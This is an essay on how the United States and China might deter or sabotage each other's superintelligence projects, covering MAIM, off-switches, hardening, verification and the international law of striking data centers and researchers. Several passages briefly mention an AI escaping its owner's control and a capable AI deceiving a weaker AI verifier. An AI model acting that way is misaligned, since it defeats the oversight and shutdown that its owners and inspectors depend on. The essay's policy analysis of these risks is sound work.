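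Governments can monitor large concentrations of chips from outside, but each year such concentrations are a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Without inspectors inside the laboratories, none of these proposals gives Washington and Beijing a threshold that is both observable and meaningful.

### Which threats expire

The pressure to attack early also depends on the target, because some threats stop being effective before a project succeeds, while others may remain effective long afterward.

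| Target | When an attack can no longer stop the project | What the threat can do after the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | When the owner has enough chips | Slow further expansion |
| Researchers | When AI can do the research | Very little |
| Model weights | When copies are widespread | Theft can still narrow the gap |
| Data centers and power | When the owner can block attacks or move the work | Limit how many copies run |
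| Trade and materials | Usually too slow to stop it | Punish, while the owner still needs them |
| Civilian infrastructure | Does not stop it directly | Punish, unless AI removes the attacker's access |
| Cities, with nuclear weapons | Does not stop it directly | Punish, if the weapons survive |

The earlier example of the alarm shows why an expiring threat encourages haste. The government thought there was a 32 percent chance that the project was dangerous, an attack cost 100, and a dangerous project that succeeded would cost 1,000. Suppose an attack now has an 80 percent chance of working, and in six months the government will know for certain whether the project is dangerous. The average cost of each choice is:

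- Attack now: 164
- Wait, if an attack will then have only a 40 percent chance of working: 224
- Wait, if an attack will still have an 80 percent chance of working: 96

A government that expects to lose its chance to attack does better by attacking now, even though the project is probably harmless. One that expects to keep that chance does better by waiting, and most of the time it will find no reason to attack.

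Threats against the economy or cities give a government more time, because it can wait for proof and still punish the rival. But these threats still work after the project succeeds only if the winner remains vulnerable to them. If nuclear arsenals survive, as Fearon expects, the loser still has a strong deterrent and never had much need to attack early. If superintelligence can disable those arsenals, threats against cities also stop working once the rival has it, so the government again has to act before then.

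Lasting threats also don't help if a government accidentally loses control of its AI, because it can no longer stop the system, even to save its cities.

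## Leaving AI assets exposed or protecting them

A government that expects a rival to sabotage its AI projects has reason to protect them. MAIM's defenders advise it to limit that protection, because its rivals fear a project that no outsider can stop. Two RAND proposals from 2026 recommend protection, and Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative that adds a promise of massive retaliation.

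### What MAIM asks an owner to give up

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states agree to keep their AI projects vulnerable. States would leave their data centers unfortified, build them far from cities, open them to inspection and share off-switches.

The promise not to fortify follows the logic of the ABM Treaty, which left cities open to retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation. But an owner who doesn't fortify gives up protection against every attacker, and the rival may not be the most likely one. After Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf, a company there has good reason to want air defenses even if it never trains a frontier model. A ban would also be hard to define. Inspectors can see a concrete roof, but they would struggle to tell whether a company had improved its network security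 to keep out criminals or Chinese intelligence.

AI projects may become less vulnerable even if nobody fortifies them, because companies are learning to spread training over many sites. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power centralized. Companies would then lose the protection that multiple sites offer against ordinary fires and power failures.

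Building data centers in remote places would keep attacks on them away from cities. Delaney would also separate them from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage killed fewer people and was less likely to start a war. A data center used only to train frontier models could be disabled without interrupting a bank's services. But the owner would need separate buildings and power lines, and could not easily rent the chips to customers when a training run ended.

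Moving data centers away from cities reduces the harm each attack would do, but it also makes an attack easier to order, so there might be more attacks. In the earlier example, the attacker would lose 100 by attacking and had an 80 percent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, so attacking made sense if the project was more than 12.5 percent likely to be dangerous. If moving the data centers cut the attacker's loss to 60, the threshold would fall to 7.5 percent.

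A shared off-switch would let a rival stop a project without damaging it. One possible design uses chips that need a new electronic permit every few days and stop working if either of the two governments withholds it. Nobody would die, and the chips would start again once they settled their dispute.

But the owner would give a foreign government power over one of its most important industries. The rival might use the switch to win a trade dispute, or on the first day of a war over Taiwan. A switch that stopped both countries' projects at once would discourage casual use, though a country that was far behind would lose little by using it. Hackers might also steal the codes. Even the suspicion of such a device led China's internet regulator to summon Nvidia in July 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and that adding them would be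 a gift to hackers.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to reply, which only a country with survivable weapons can do. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War. They think the race to AGI is dangerous because governments expect whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to keep its long-term options open, and they don't propose a way to win the race or slow it down.

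Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would be less likely to interrupt its progress. It would also develop ways to counter adversaries' new military uses of AI before they led to aggression. If a rival used AI to find American submarines, for example, the navy would need decoys or quieter boats before the rival could exploit the discovery.

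*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), by an anonymous reviewer, lists hardening, redundancy, dispersal and protection for personnel among the protective measures. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up the development of countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous foreign applications.

According to the same reviewer, the strategy rejects a sprint to AGI because a sprint relies on too many assumptions. The United States has to reach AGI first, the benefits have to come quickly, rivals must not attack beforehand, the advantage has to last, and society has to cope with the disruption. If each of these were independent and 80 percent likely, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

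The reviewer sees a contradiction in doubting that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on an intelligence center to spot dangerous applications. Some applications are easier to spot than research, which answers part of the objection. A new missile or submarine detector needs tests and factories, which satellites and spies can observe, while research may need only a data center that already exists. The objection still applies to cyberweapons, which can stay hidden until someone uses them.

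Resilience can also slow a project down. By the earlier formula, a project that kept a fifth of its chips idle as a reserve would fall about six weeks behind. A company could avoid most of that delay by using the spare chips to serve customers until it needed them, but it would then have to cut off those customers after an attack.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. As he sets it out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, it has four parts:

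- Restraint: the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- Intelligence: the United States learns as much as it can about AI in China and elsewhere, watches for accidents and misuse, and improves its ability to identify attackers.
- Investment: the United States keeps up in developing and using AI, so that it never falls far enough behind to act out of desperation.
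- Resilience: the United States disperses, conceals, hardens and actively defends its AI infrastructure, keeps backups, and prepares the rest of society to function during an attack.

Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks promises would give them a basis for further steps. He also wants the United States to have many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

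Restraint would include not using AI to subjugate other countries. Delaney suggests making such a promise more binding by writing it into the rules that govern American models. A model would have to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would still need proof that the models in use followed the rule, and Delaney expects the United States to be reluctant to accept this constraint.

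The strategy also has a problem if both countries adopt it, because each would try to learn everything about the other's projects while hiding its own. If both hid them well, neither would have the knowledge that Mazarr expects to reassure them. Schelling's advice to help an enemy protect its weapons doesn't fully apply here, because a well-protected AI project, unlike a missile in a submarine, might become more dangerous over time. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems is less alarming, because it limits what a rival's AI could do but doesn't make either country's AI project harder to stop.

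Mazarr's case depends on the advantage arriving gradually. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, with some fields advancing long before others. Scientists would still have to confirm an AI's discoveries, and factories would have to make the products, which could take years. He adds that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that a single profound threshold could change this. AI took on a growing share of the research at Anthropic during 2026, which makes such a threshold easier to imagine, although faster research would not by itself speed up manufacturing.

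An AI takeoff of intermediate speed may be the most dangerous. Delaney points out that a very fast takeoff could happen before China reacted, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. A takeoff lasting months or a few years would give China both a reason to attack and the time to do it.

### Protection with a promise of massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a third option, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, makes it hard for an enemy to tell how advanced they are or where to strike, and commits in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage. They call this risky, but it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory, and they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines and agreed steps of escalation.

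Unlike hardening, which deters by denial, the promise of retaliation deters by punishment. That promise is most believable as a response to missiles landing on American soil, and much less so as a response to a cyberattack that spoils a training run and kills nobody. China would probably try that kind of sabotage first. After such an attack, a president who had promised massive retaliation would have to start a much larger conflict or break the promise. Proportionate retaliation would be easier to carry out but less frightening.

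The United States would also have to know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, because an attacker could imitate another country's code and habits. A third country might sabotage an American laboratory, hoping the United States would blame China.

Delaney's later advice for those who prefer an American lead over MAIM is somewhat milder. It keeps the hardening and the threat of severe retaliation, but adds commitments meant to convince China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it. Secrecy would make those commitments harder to believe.

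### One suspected recursion under each policy

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company may have handed all its research over to AI. Its programmers have stopped writing code, and it has moved chips from serving customers to a secret project. What happens next depends on whether the United States has chosen to leave its AI assets exposed or to protect them.

| Policy | Who can stop the project | How | What might start a war |
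|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed vulnerability | China or the owner | Inspection, then the off-switch, then sabotage | A false alarm, or an off-switch that fails |
| AGI Rideout | Mainly the owner | The company or Washington decides to stop | China attacks because it expects to fall permanently behind |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Mainly the owner | The same, perhaps after talks with Beijing | China breaks its promise after a sudden leap |
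| Hardening and massive retaliation | Mainly the owner | The same | China attacks hard enough to get through, and Washington retaliates |

Protection therefore leaves the decision largely to the company and the American government. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes how the government might make it, by setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made further automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. The government could not do this without preparation, and incentives might not be enough to persuade a company that thought it was weeks from superintelligence.

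The earlier numbers show how protection would affect Beijing's decision. Beijing thinks there is a 32 percent chance that the project is dangerous, and it would lose 1,000 if a dangerous project succeeded. Hardening lowers an attack's chance of success from 80 percent to 30 percent. Beijing also thinks that if it attacks, a promise of massive retaliation creates a one-in-five chance of losing another 1,000, which adds an average of 200 to its losses from attacking. The last two columns give the average loss an attack would prevent at two levels of suspicion.

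| | Cost of attacking | Loss prevented, 32% suspicion | Loss prevented, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 100 | 256 | 720 |
| Hardened | 100 | 96 | 270 |
| Hardened, with promised retaliation | 300 | 96 | 270 |

On weak evidence that a project was dangerous, Beijing would attack if the project were exposed but wait if it were hardened. Waiting would be better if the alarm were false, as it would be about two times in three. At 90 percent suspicion, Beijing would attack even a hardened project unless fear of retaliation held it back, in which case a project that was very probably dangerous would continue.

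Hardening could make attacks rarer but more violent, because Beijing could also use heavier weapons. If those weapons doubled its chance of success against a hardened site to 60 percent, then at 90 percent suspicion an attack would prevent an average loss of 540, and Beijing would attack if it expected to lose less than that by doing so.

The RAND proposals look better if the advantage does arrive gradually. If Beijing stood to lose only 200 by being beaten in the race, then at 32 percent suspicion an attack on an exposed project would prevent an average loss of 51, so Beijing would leave the project alone. At 90 percent, an attack would prevent an average loss of 144 if the project were exposed and 54 if it were hardened. Hardening would then prevent an attack only when suspicion was strong, and much of Beijing's restraint would come from the gradual pace.

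Protection is most dangerous while it is being built. As in the earlier example of an expiring threat, Beijing would have a reason to attack before a bunker was finished. Attacking then would mean an average loss of 164, while waiting for proof would mean a loss of 256 once the site was hardened. An owner could reduce this danger by dispersing its chips gradually for commercial reasons, or by agreeing with its rival on what each may protect.

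Under agreed vulnerability, an off-switch lets a government stop the project at a smaller loss, but it could make stopping too tempting. If the switch always worked and Beijing lost only 10 by using it, Beijing would gain by using it whenever it saw more than a 1 percent chance of danger. The two governments would probably have to limit how often either could use it, or make the user pay compensation for a false alarm.

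If the main danger is losing control of the AI, its owner might want to be able to shut it down as much as a rival does. American officials would already struggle to cut the power to an escaped system, and a hardened data center with its own power plant would be harder for both them and a rival to shut down.

### Keeping thieves out without shutting rivals out

Agreed vulnerability is hard to combine with good security. A RAND scale for protecting model weights runs from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. Delaney lists staying below level 5 among the policies that would support MAIM, because rivals could then see into a project and disrupt it by cyberattack, with less need for missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject security strong enough to keep out a superpower, though they want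 laboratories to keep out terrorists.

A laboratory can't count on staying between those levels. A weakness left open for China is also open to Russia and North Korea, and the risk of theft can rise even if the laboratory's defenses don't change. Suppose ten criminal groups each have a 2 percent chance of stealing a model in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. If better AI tools raise each group's chance to 6 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 46 percent.

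The United States may not be able to choose how exposed its AI assets are. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, describes the supply chain for American AI infrastructure as highly exposed to espionage and to operations that would cut off supplies. American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, so even a fortified data center could contain parts that an enemy had tampered with before they arrived.

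Inspections could avoid part of this conflict. A laboratory could defend itself as well as possible against everyone and still admit inspectors from a rival state, such as China, under agreed rules. The rival would get the information it needed without the laboratory leaving a weakness for others to exploit. The inspectors might still try to steal a model, so the rules would have to limit what they saw.

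### Verification in place of espionage

A government can't be sure what foreign spies have learned about its AI projects, so it doesn't know whether they have reassured or alarmed their own government. Inspections would give both governments the same evidence. Each would declare its large data centers, and chips that reported their location would help the other check that no chips had been moved. Inspectors would then examine what the chips were doing.

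Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI verifiers to check whether a project has kept to agreed limits. An AI system on the site would read the project's code and records and report only whether the project had complied, so foreign inspectors would never see trade secrets. Both governments would have to trust the verifier, however, and either might suspect the other of planting a flaw in it. A project run by very capable AI might also deceive a weaker verifier.

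Delaney thinks verification is crucial if a balance based on mutual vulnerability is to last for years, because without it each government would feel pressure to race ahead in secret before the other did. Verification has to be fast as well as accurate. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of discovering a secret recursion each month, it has a 26 percent chance of staying hidden for six months and a 64 percent chance of staying hidden for two. Better inspections would help with a six-month recursion, but one that took a few days could be over before the next visit.

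Verification could replace much of the spying but not all the threats, because a government that discovers a violation still needs some way to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja would keep the ability to disable the project for that reason. Under Mazarr's strategy, China would have promised not to attack, so it would have to respond to a violation with sanctions or diplomacy, or break its promise.

Of these tools, locating chips is closest to practical use. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country its chips were operating in, but a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. Checking what a chip is computing without exposing secrets is much harder. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called research on how to carry out such measures "early yet promising." An AI verifier that both Washington and Beijing would trust is only a proposal,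 and inspecting declared sites cannot rule out hidden ones.

Washington and Beijing also haven't agreed on any limits for these tools to check. Delaney recommends funding verification research whether or not one favors MAIM, so that governments can enforce a pause or other limits on AI if they later decide they need to.

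## What law and ethics say about each kind of target

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement on AI also has to know which responses are lawful. Lawyers ask separately whether a state may use force at all and whether, once fighting has begun, it may hit a particular target. The second answer doesn't depend on the first, so a state defending itself can still commit a war crime, and an attack on an enemy air base can be lawful even if the attacker started the war illegally.

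### Whether a state may use or threaten force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other's territory or independence. The two exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council under Article 42 and self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs." The United States and China can each veto any Council resolution, so a strike on either country's AI would have to qualify as self-defense to be lawful.

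The ban covers threats as well as attacks. In its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. Its example was a threat meant to make a state follow, or not follow, "certain political or economic paths." A warning that Washington will bomb a data center unless Beijing stops a training run looks much like such a threat, unless the bombing itself would be self-defense.

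This fits awkwardly with MAIM, whose supporters want governments to agree on the steps of escalation in advance. A government that publishes a list of the missile strikes it is willing to carry out is more clearly making a threat than one that prepares strikes without announcing them.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence," with its survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that part of the opinion, and it was adopted on the president's casting vote. A government frightened by a rival's superintelligence might cite this passage, but it would still have to show that it was defending itself against an armed attack.

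### Whether seeking dominance is an act of war

Current law gives little support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claims that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate response. Under the UN Charter, self-defense requires an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found no rule limiting how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted, so a state that has accepted none may build weapons even if they terrify its neighbors.

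A better argument is that a state may defend itself before it is attacked, which most lawyers accept if the attack is imminent. The traditional standard comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defense had to be instant and overwhelming, leaving "no moment of deliberation."

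Two law professors disagreed on West Point's blog Articles of War about whether Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 met a modern version of that standard. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), Nicholas Tsagourias argues that a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" to prevent a catastrophe. He notes that the United States, Britain and Australia also look at more than timing. Terry Gill replies in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the widest version of this view would make self-defense "virtually synonymous with preventive war." Gill would require persuasive evidence that the enemy can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, has taken concrete steps toward one, and can't be stopped in another way.

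Even by the factors Tsagourias uses, a race to superintelligence would be a harder case than Iran:

| Factor | Iran, as Tsagourias sees it | A rival's bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the attack | A nuclear strike | Unknown, perhaps worse |
| Capability | Months from a weapon | Uncertain until the system exists |
| Past attacks | Repeated, by Iran and its allies | None recently between the United States and China |
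| Stated intentions | Leaders called for Israel's destruction | No announced plan to attack |
| Later chances to act | Israel said there were none | Possibly none |

The last row is the best point in favor of Hendrycks and Khoja. But under Tsagourias's test, self-defense still depends on whether an armed attack is coming. A country that used superintelligence to become enormously rich and make everyone else depend on it could dominate its rivals without attacking them. Self-defense fits an accident even less well, because a laboratory that loses control of its system isn't planning to attack anyone.

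Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt. Gill explains that this would be slow because the ban on force is a peremptory norm. States can't set such a norm aside by private agreement, so nearly all of them would have to accept a new exception. Israel's reactor raids did not create one. The Security Council treated the 1981 raid as unlawful, according to an essay on the legal site Just Security. The raid on Syria drew little protest, but Gill doesn't count silence as consent.

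Gill allows that some illegal uses of force, such as the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, may be excusable if negotiation is practically hopeless and the force doesn't exceed what the emergency requires. A government could fairly claim that excuse if it disabled one data center after talks and inspections had failed, but not if it bombed 50 of them during negotiations.

A treaty could settle many arguments about evidence among its members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text, would do so by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It would also have members assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent such projects in countries outside the agreement. But a treaty can't bind a country that hasn't joined, so bombing a nonmember's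 data center would still need a justification under the Charter.

### Sabotage that falls short of force

The law is less settled for cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual*, an international expert group's account of how existing law applies to them, compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of ordinary force. The experts agreed that Stuxnet, which broke Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, which would have allowed Iran to respond with force. By that reasoning, wrecking thousands of chips would probably be a use of force, while spoiling a training run without physical damage probably would not.

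Sabotage below that level can still be illegal. A state may not coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, and forcing a government to abandon a research program is plausibly coercion of this kind. Many governments also think that a cyber operation can violate a country's sovereignty, though Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule prohibiting such operations. International law does not generally prohibit spying, so stealing a model may be easier to defend legally than sabotaging one.

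A state that suffers an illegal act may respond with countermeasures, which are peaceful acts that would normally be illegal. Building superintelligence breaks no general rule of international law today, so it gives a rival no grounds for countermeasures. If both countries had signed a treaty against it, a violation could make limited cyber sabotage lawful.

States can also plead necessity when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The plea doesn't require the other side to have done anything wrong, so it fits accidents better than a claim of self-defense does. A government might use it to justify remotely disabling a system that was escaping its owner's control, but the plea would not excuse a missile strike.

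### The rules on targets

Once states are fighting, the main rules on targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. China has joined it. The United States has not, but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 48 requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives.
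- Article 51 bans direct attacks on civilians, as well as attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Article 52 allows attacks only on objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

Article 51 also prohibits "threats of violence the primary purpose of which is to spread terror" among civilians (Crimes of War, *Art 51*). In wartime, then, a threat against cities can be illegal even if nobody carries it out. According to the German legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, these rules apply from the first shot, so a surprise attack on an AI project would have to comply with them too.

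### A military training cluster

A data center where an army trains its own targeting system is the easiest case. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* treats centers that train, update or run military AI as military objectives. But having trained such a system in the past is not enough, because destroying the building gains nothing if the army has moved the finished model elsewhere and has no further plans for the site.

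An object can also become a target because of its intended future use, as Articles of War's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains. Just Security argues that an attacker should be nearly certain of that use, and that a company's contract with the military doesn't prove that a particular building serves the military. This is a serious obstacle for MAIM, because an attacker would need good evidence that an army was going to use the data center itself. It wouldn't be enough that a commercial laboratory was training a general model there that any army would find useful, and the possibility that the model will one day decide the balance of power is too speculative.

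### A commercial data center

Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Iranian state television said the aim was to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military. Just Security points out that an attacker must establish that role before firing, and that the prevailing view is to treat a building as civilian when in doubt. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026), says legality depends on what "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is doing for the military. The digital rights group SMEX thinks data centers should not be lawful targets at all, which goes further than current law.

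Many buildings serve both soldiers and civilians. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin's *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* stresses that the law has no separate category for them, so an object is either a military objective or civilian. Suppose a data center has 10,000 servers and the army uses 500. Under the view that Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel, the whole building is a target, and an attacker need not count the other 9,500 servers as civilian losses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count them, and would also require the attacker to consider whether it could disable only the army's 500, perhaps with a cyber operation.

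Both views count injuries to people inside and nearby. They also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths after a hospital loses its records, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working.

Spreading a project over many sites gives it some legal as well as physical protection. If an army trains a model across ten data centers, destroying one gains the attacker roughly a tenth as much as destroying a single large site would. The harm to nearby civilians may be just as great, so the attack is more likely to be disproportionate. Governments also have a duty to keep military work apart from civilian services where they can, which supports proposals to build separate data centers for frontier training.

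States disagree about whether a cyber operation against the same building would legally be an "attack." In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) reviewed governments' published positions for the UN's disarmament research institute. Of the 24 states that mentioned what counts as an attack, six required something like physical harm, 12 took a broader view, and six left the matter open. France, which takes the broader view, counts an operation that stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily.

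Only 11 states had addressed whether data is an "object." Seven thought it was, two thought it wasn't, and two wanted more study. If data is an object, the weights of a commercial model have the same protection as a commercial building. If it isn't, and deleting it causes no physical harm, then erasing the weights of a purely commercial model in wartime might not be an "attack," and the proportionality rule would not apply.

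### A power plant

A power plant is civilian unless it contributes effectively to military action and its loss would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* adds that an attacker has to consider the foreseeable effects on water, food and hospitals, and look for a less harmful way to achieve the same result. A generator that supplies only a military training cluster would often be a lawful target. Attacking a public grid that also supplies the cluster is much harder to justify, especially if the cluster has backup power, because the attack might then black out a city and barely interrupt the training. Blacking out the city to make its government give in would be illegal whatever the cluster was doing.

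Some American technology companies have contracted for nuclear power to run their data centers. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking a nuclear power station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, with narrow exceptions. The United States rejects absolute immunity for such plants but recognizes that attacking them may require extra precautions.

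### A civilian researcher

Outside a war, a government that sends agents to kill a foreign researcher violates that person's right to life and the other country's sovereignty. During a war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Michael Schmitt's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) lists the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation. The person's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or protected people and property, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side at the other's expense. The third condition concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind, so Schmitt thinks a scientist forced to work on a weapon can still meet it.

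Weapons scientists usually fail the second condition, because the ICRC treats research and design as indirect participation. At the ICRC's expert meetings, some participants doubted that this should apply in extreme cases, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War. Schmitt, who attended, found the exception compelling. He would ask how advanced the program is and how critical the person's work is to it. Tsagourias also thinks that scientists whose expertise is hard to replace can be lawful targets. But Völkerrechtsblog describes an overwhelming consensus among academic experts against treating scientists as direct participants.

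An AI researcher at a commercial company would be protected under nearly all of these views. Schmitt says that doing research that happens to be useful for a weapon doesn't make someone a target. The views differ on an engineer who designs battlefield AI for a defense ministry during a war. Even then, the argument that such engineers are targetable because they are irreplaceable assumes that killing a few experts would accomplish a lot, and past killings give little support for that. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises a similar question about data center staff, who are also civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

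### A national economy

Economic pressure is the easiest kind to defend legally. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order the interruption of economic relations as a measure short of force. Most lawyers also read the Charter's ban on "force" as covering only armed force, so unilateral sanctions do not break it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention. Trade agreements may still forbid particular sanctions, and some governments, including China, call sanctions without Council approval illegal. Article 42, however, lists naval blockades with military action.

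The United States takes an unusually broad view of economic targets in wartime. It says that industries that sustain a war effort, such as oil exporting, can be military objectives. Many other states and lawyers require a closer connection to military operations. In a war with China, the American position could work against the United States, because Beijing might argue that American AI companies are targets if their revenue sustains the war.

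### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

American officials now say they would not intentionally target civilians, but during the Cold War both superpowers could destroy each other's cities and relied on the fear of such an attack as a deterrent. Most moral philosophers thought that destroying cities would be mass murder, but they disagreed about whether a government could rightly threaten this to prevent a war.

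Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, thought that deterring war could not justify threatening civilians. He imagined a holiday weekend without a single road death because every driver had a baby tied to the front bumper. No baby is hurt, but nobody thinks this is an acceptable way to prevent accidents. Ramsey wanted to aim only at military targets. He thought the prospect of many civilians dying nearby would still deter an enemy, even though nobody intended their deaths.

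In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a planner who relies on civilian deaths to deter an enemy can't treat them as a mere side effect. He considered the nuclear threat immoral, though he rejected Paul Ramsey's comparison of it to tying babies to car bumpers to deter reckless driving, since people threatened with nuclear attack could live ordinary lives. But he thought each side faced such a terrible danger that it might have to keep making the threat while it looked for another way to be safe.

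Gregory Kavka sharpened the puzzle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a country faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people, and threatening to retaliate reduces the chance to 1 percent. If deterrence fails, retaliation kills another 100 million. On average, 10 million people die without the threat and 2 million die with it. Sincerely intending to retaliate therefore saves lives on average, even though retaliating would only kill more people.

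Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. But he also saw that a good and rational leader might be unable to form that intention, knowing there would be no reason to retaliate when the time came. Ramsey considered bluffing as a possible way out, but later withdrew the idea. Even if a president is privately bluffing, the submarine crews still have to be ready to fire.

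### Whether threats against AI assets avoid the problem

A threat to disable a dangerous AI project can avoid Kavka's paradox. Stopping a project after it crosses a red line can still prevent the harm, whereas destroying a city after deterrence has failed protects nobody. If stopping the project would be justified, a government can sincerely intend to do it without intending anything wrong, which also makes the threat easier to believe.

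Whether the threat is justified depends on the evidence. In the earlier example, only 32 percent of alarms about a dangerous project were correct. If a government bombed a data center after every alarm and killed 30 workers each time, it would kill about 94 people for every dangerous project it stopped, including about 64 who worked on harmless projects. Someone who thinks each dangerous project threatens millions of lives may accept that. But any government could use the same reasoning to bomb a foreign laboratory on a weak suspicion, so the case for the threat is much stronger with inspections than without them.

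Attacking a nuclear-armed country also endangers cities, whatever the attacker aims at. If a strike carries a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, the expected death toll from that war is one million. If the owner gives in mainly because it fears that war, its citizens are again the hostages. Walzer's objection to Ramsey then applies to the attacker too, because its strategy depends on a danger it says it doesn't intend.

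Threats against the wider economy raise a milder form of the original problem. Cutting off a city's electricity to change its government's mind uses civilians as a means, and a long blackout would kill some of them. Unlike withholding medicine, refusing to sell a country advanced chips is much easier to defend, because few people think a country has a right to buy them. An agreed off-switch is the easiest to defend, because the owner has consented to it and using it on a separate training site need not hurt anyone.
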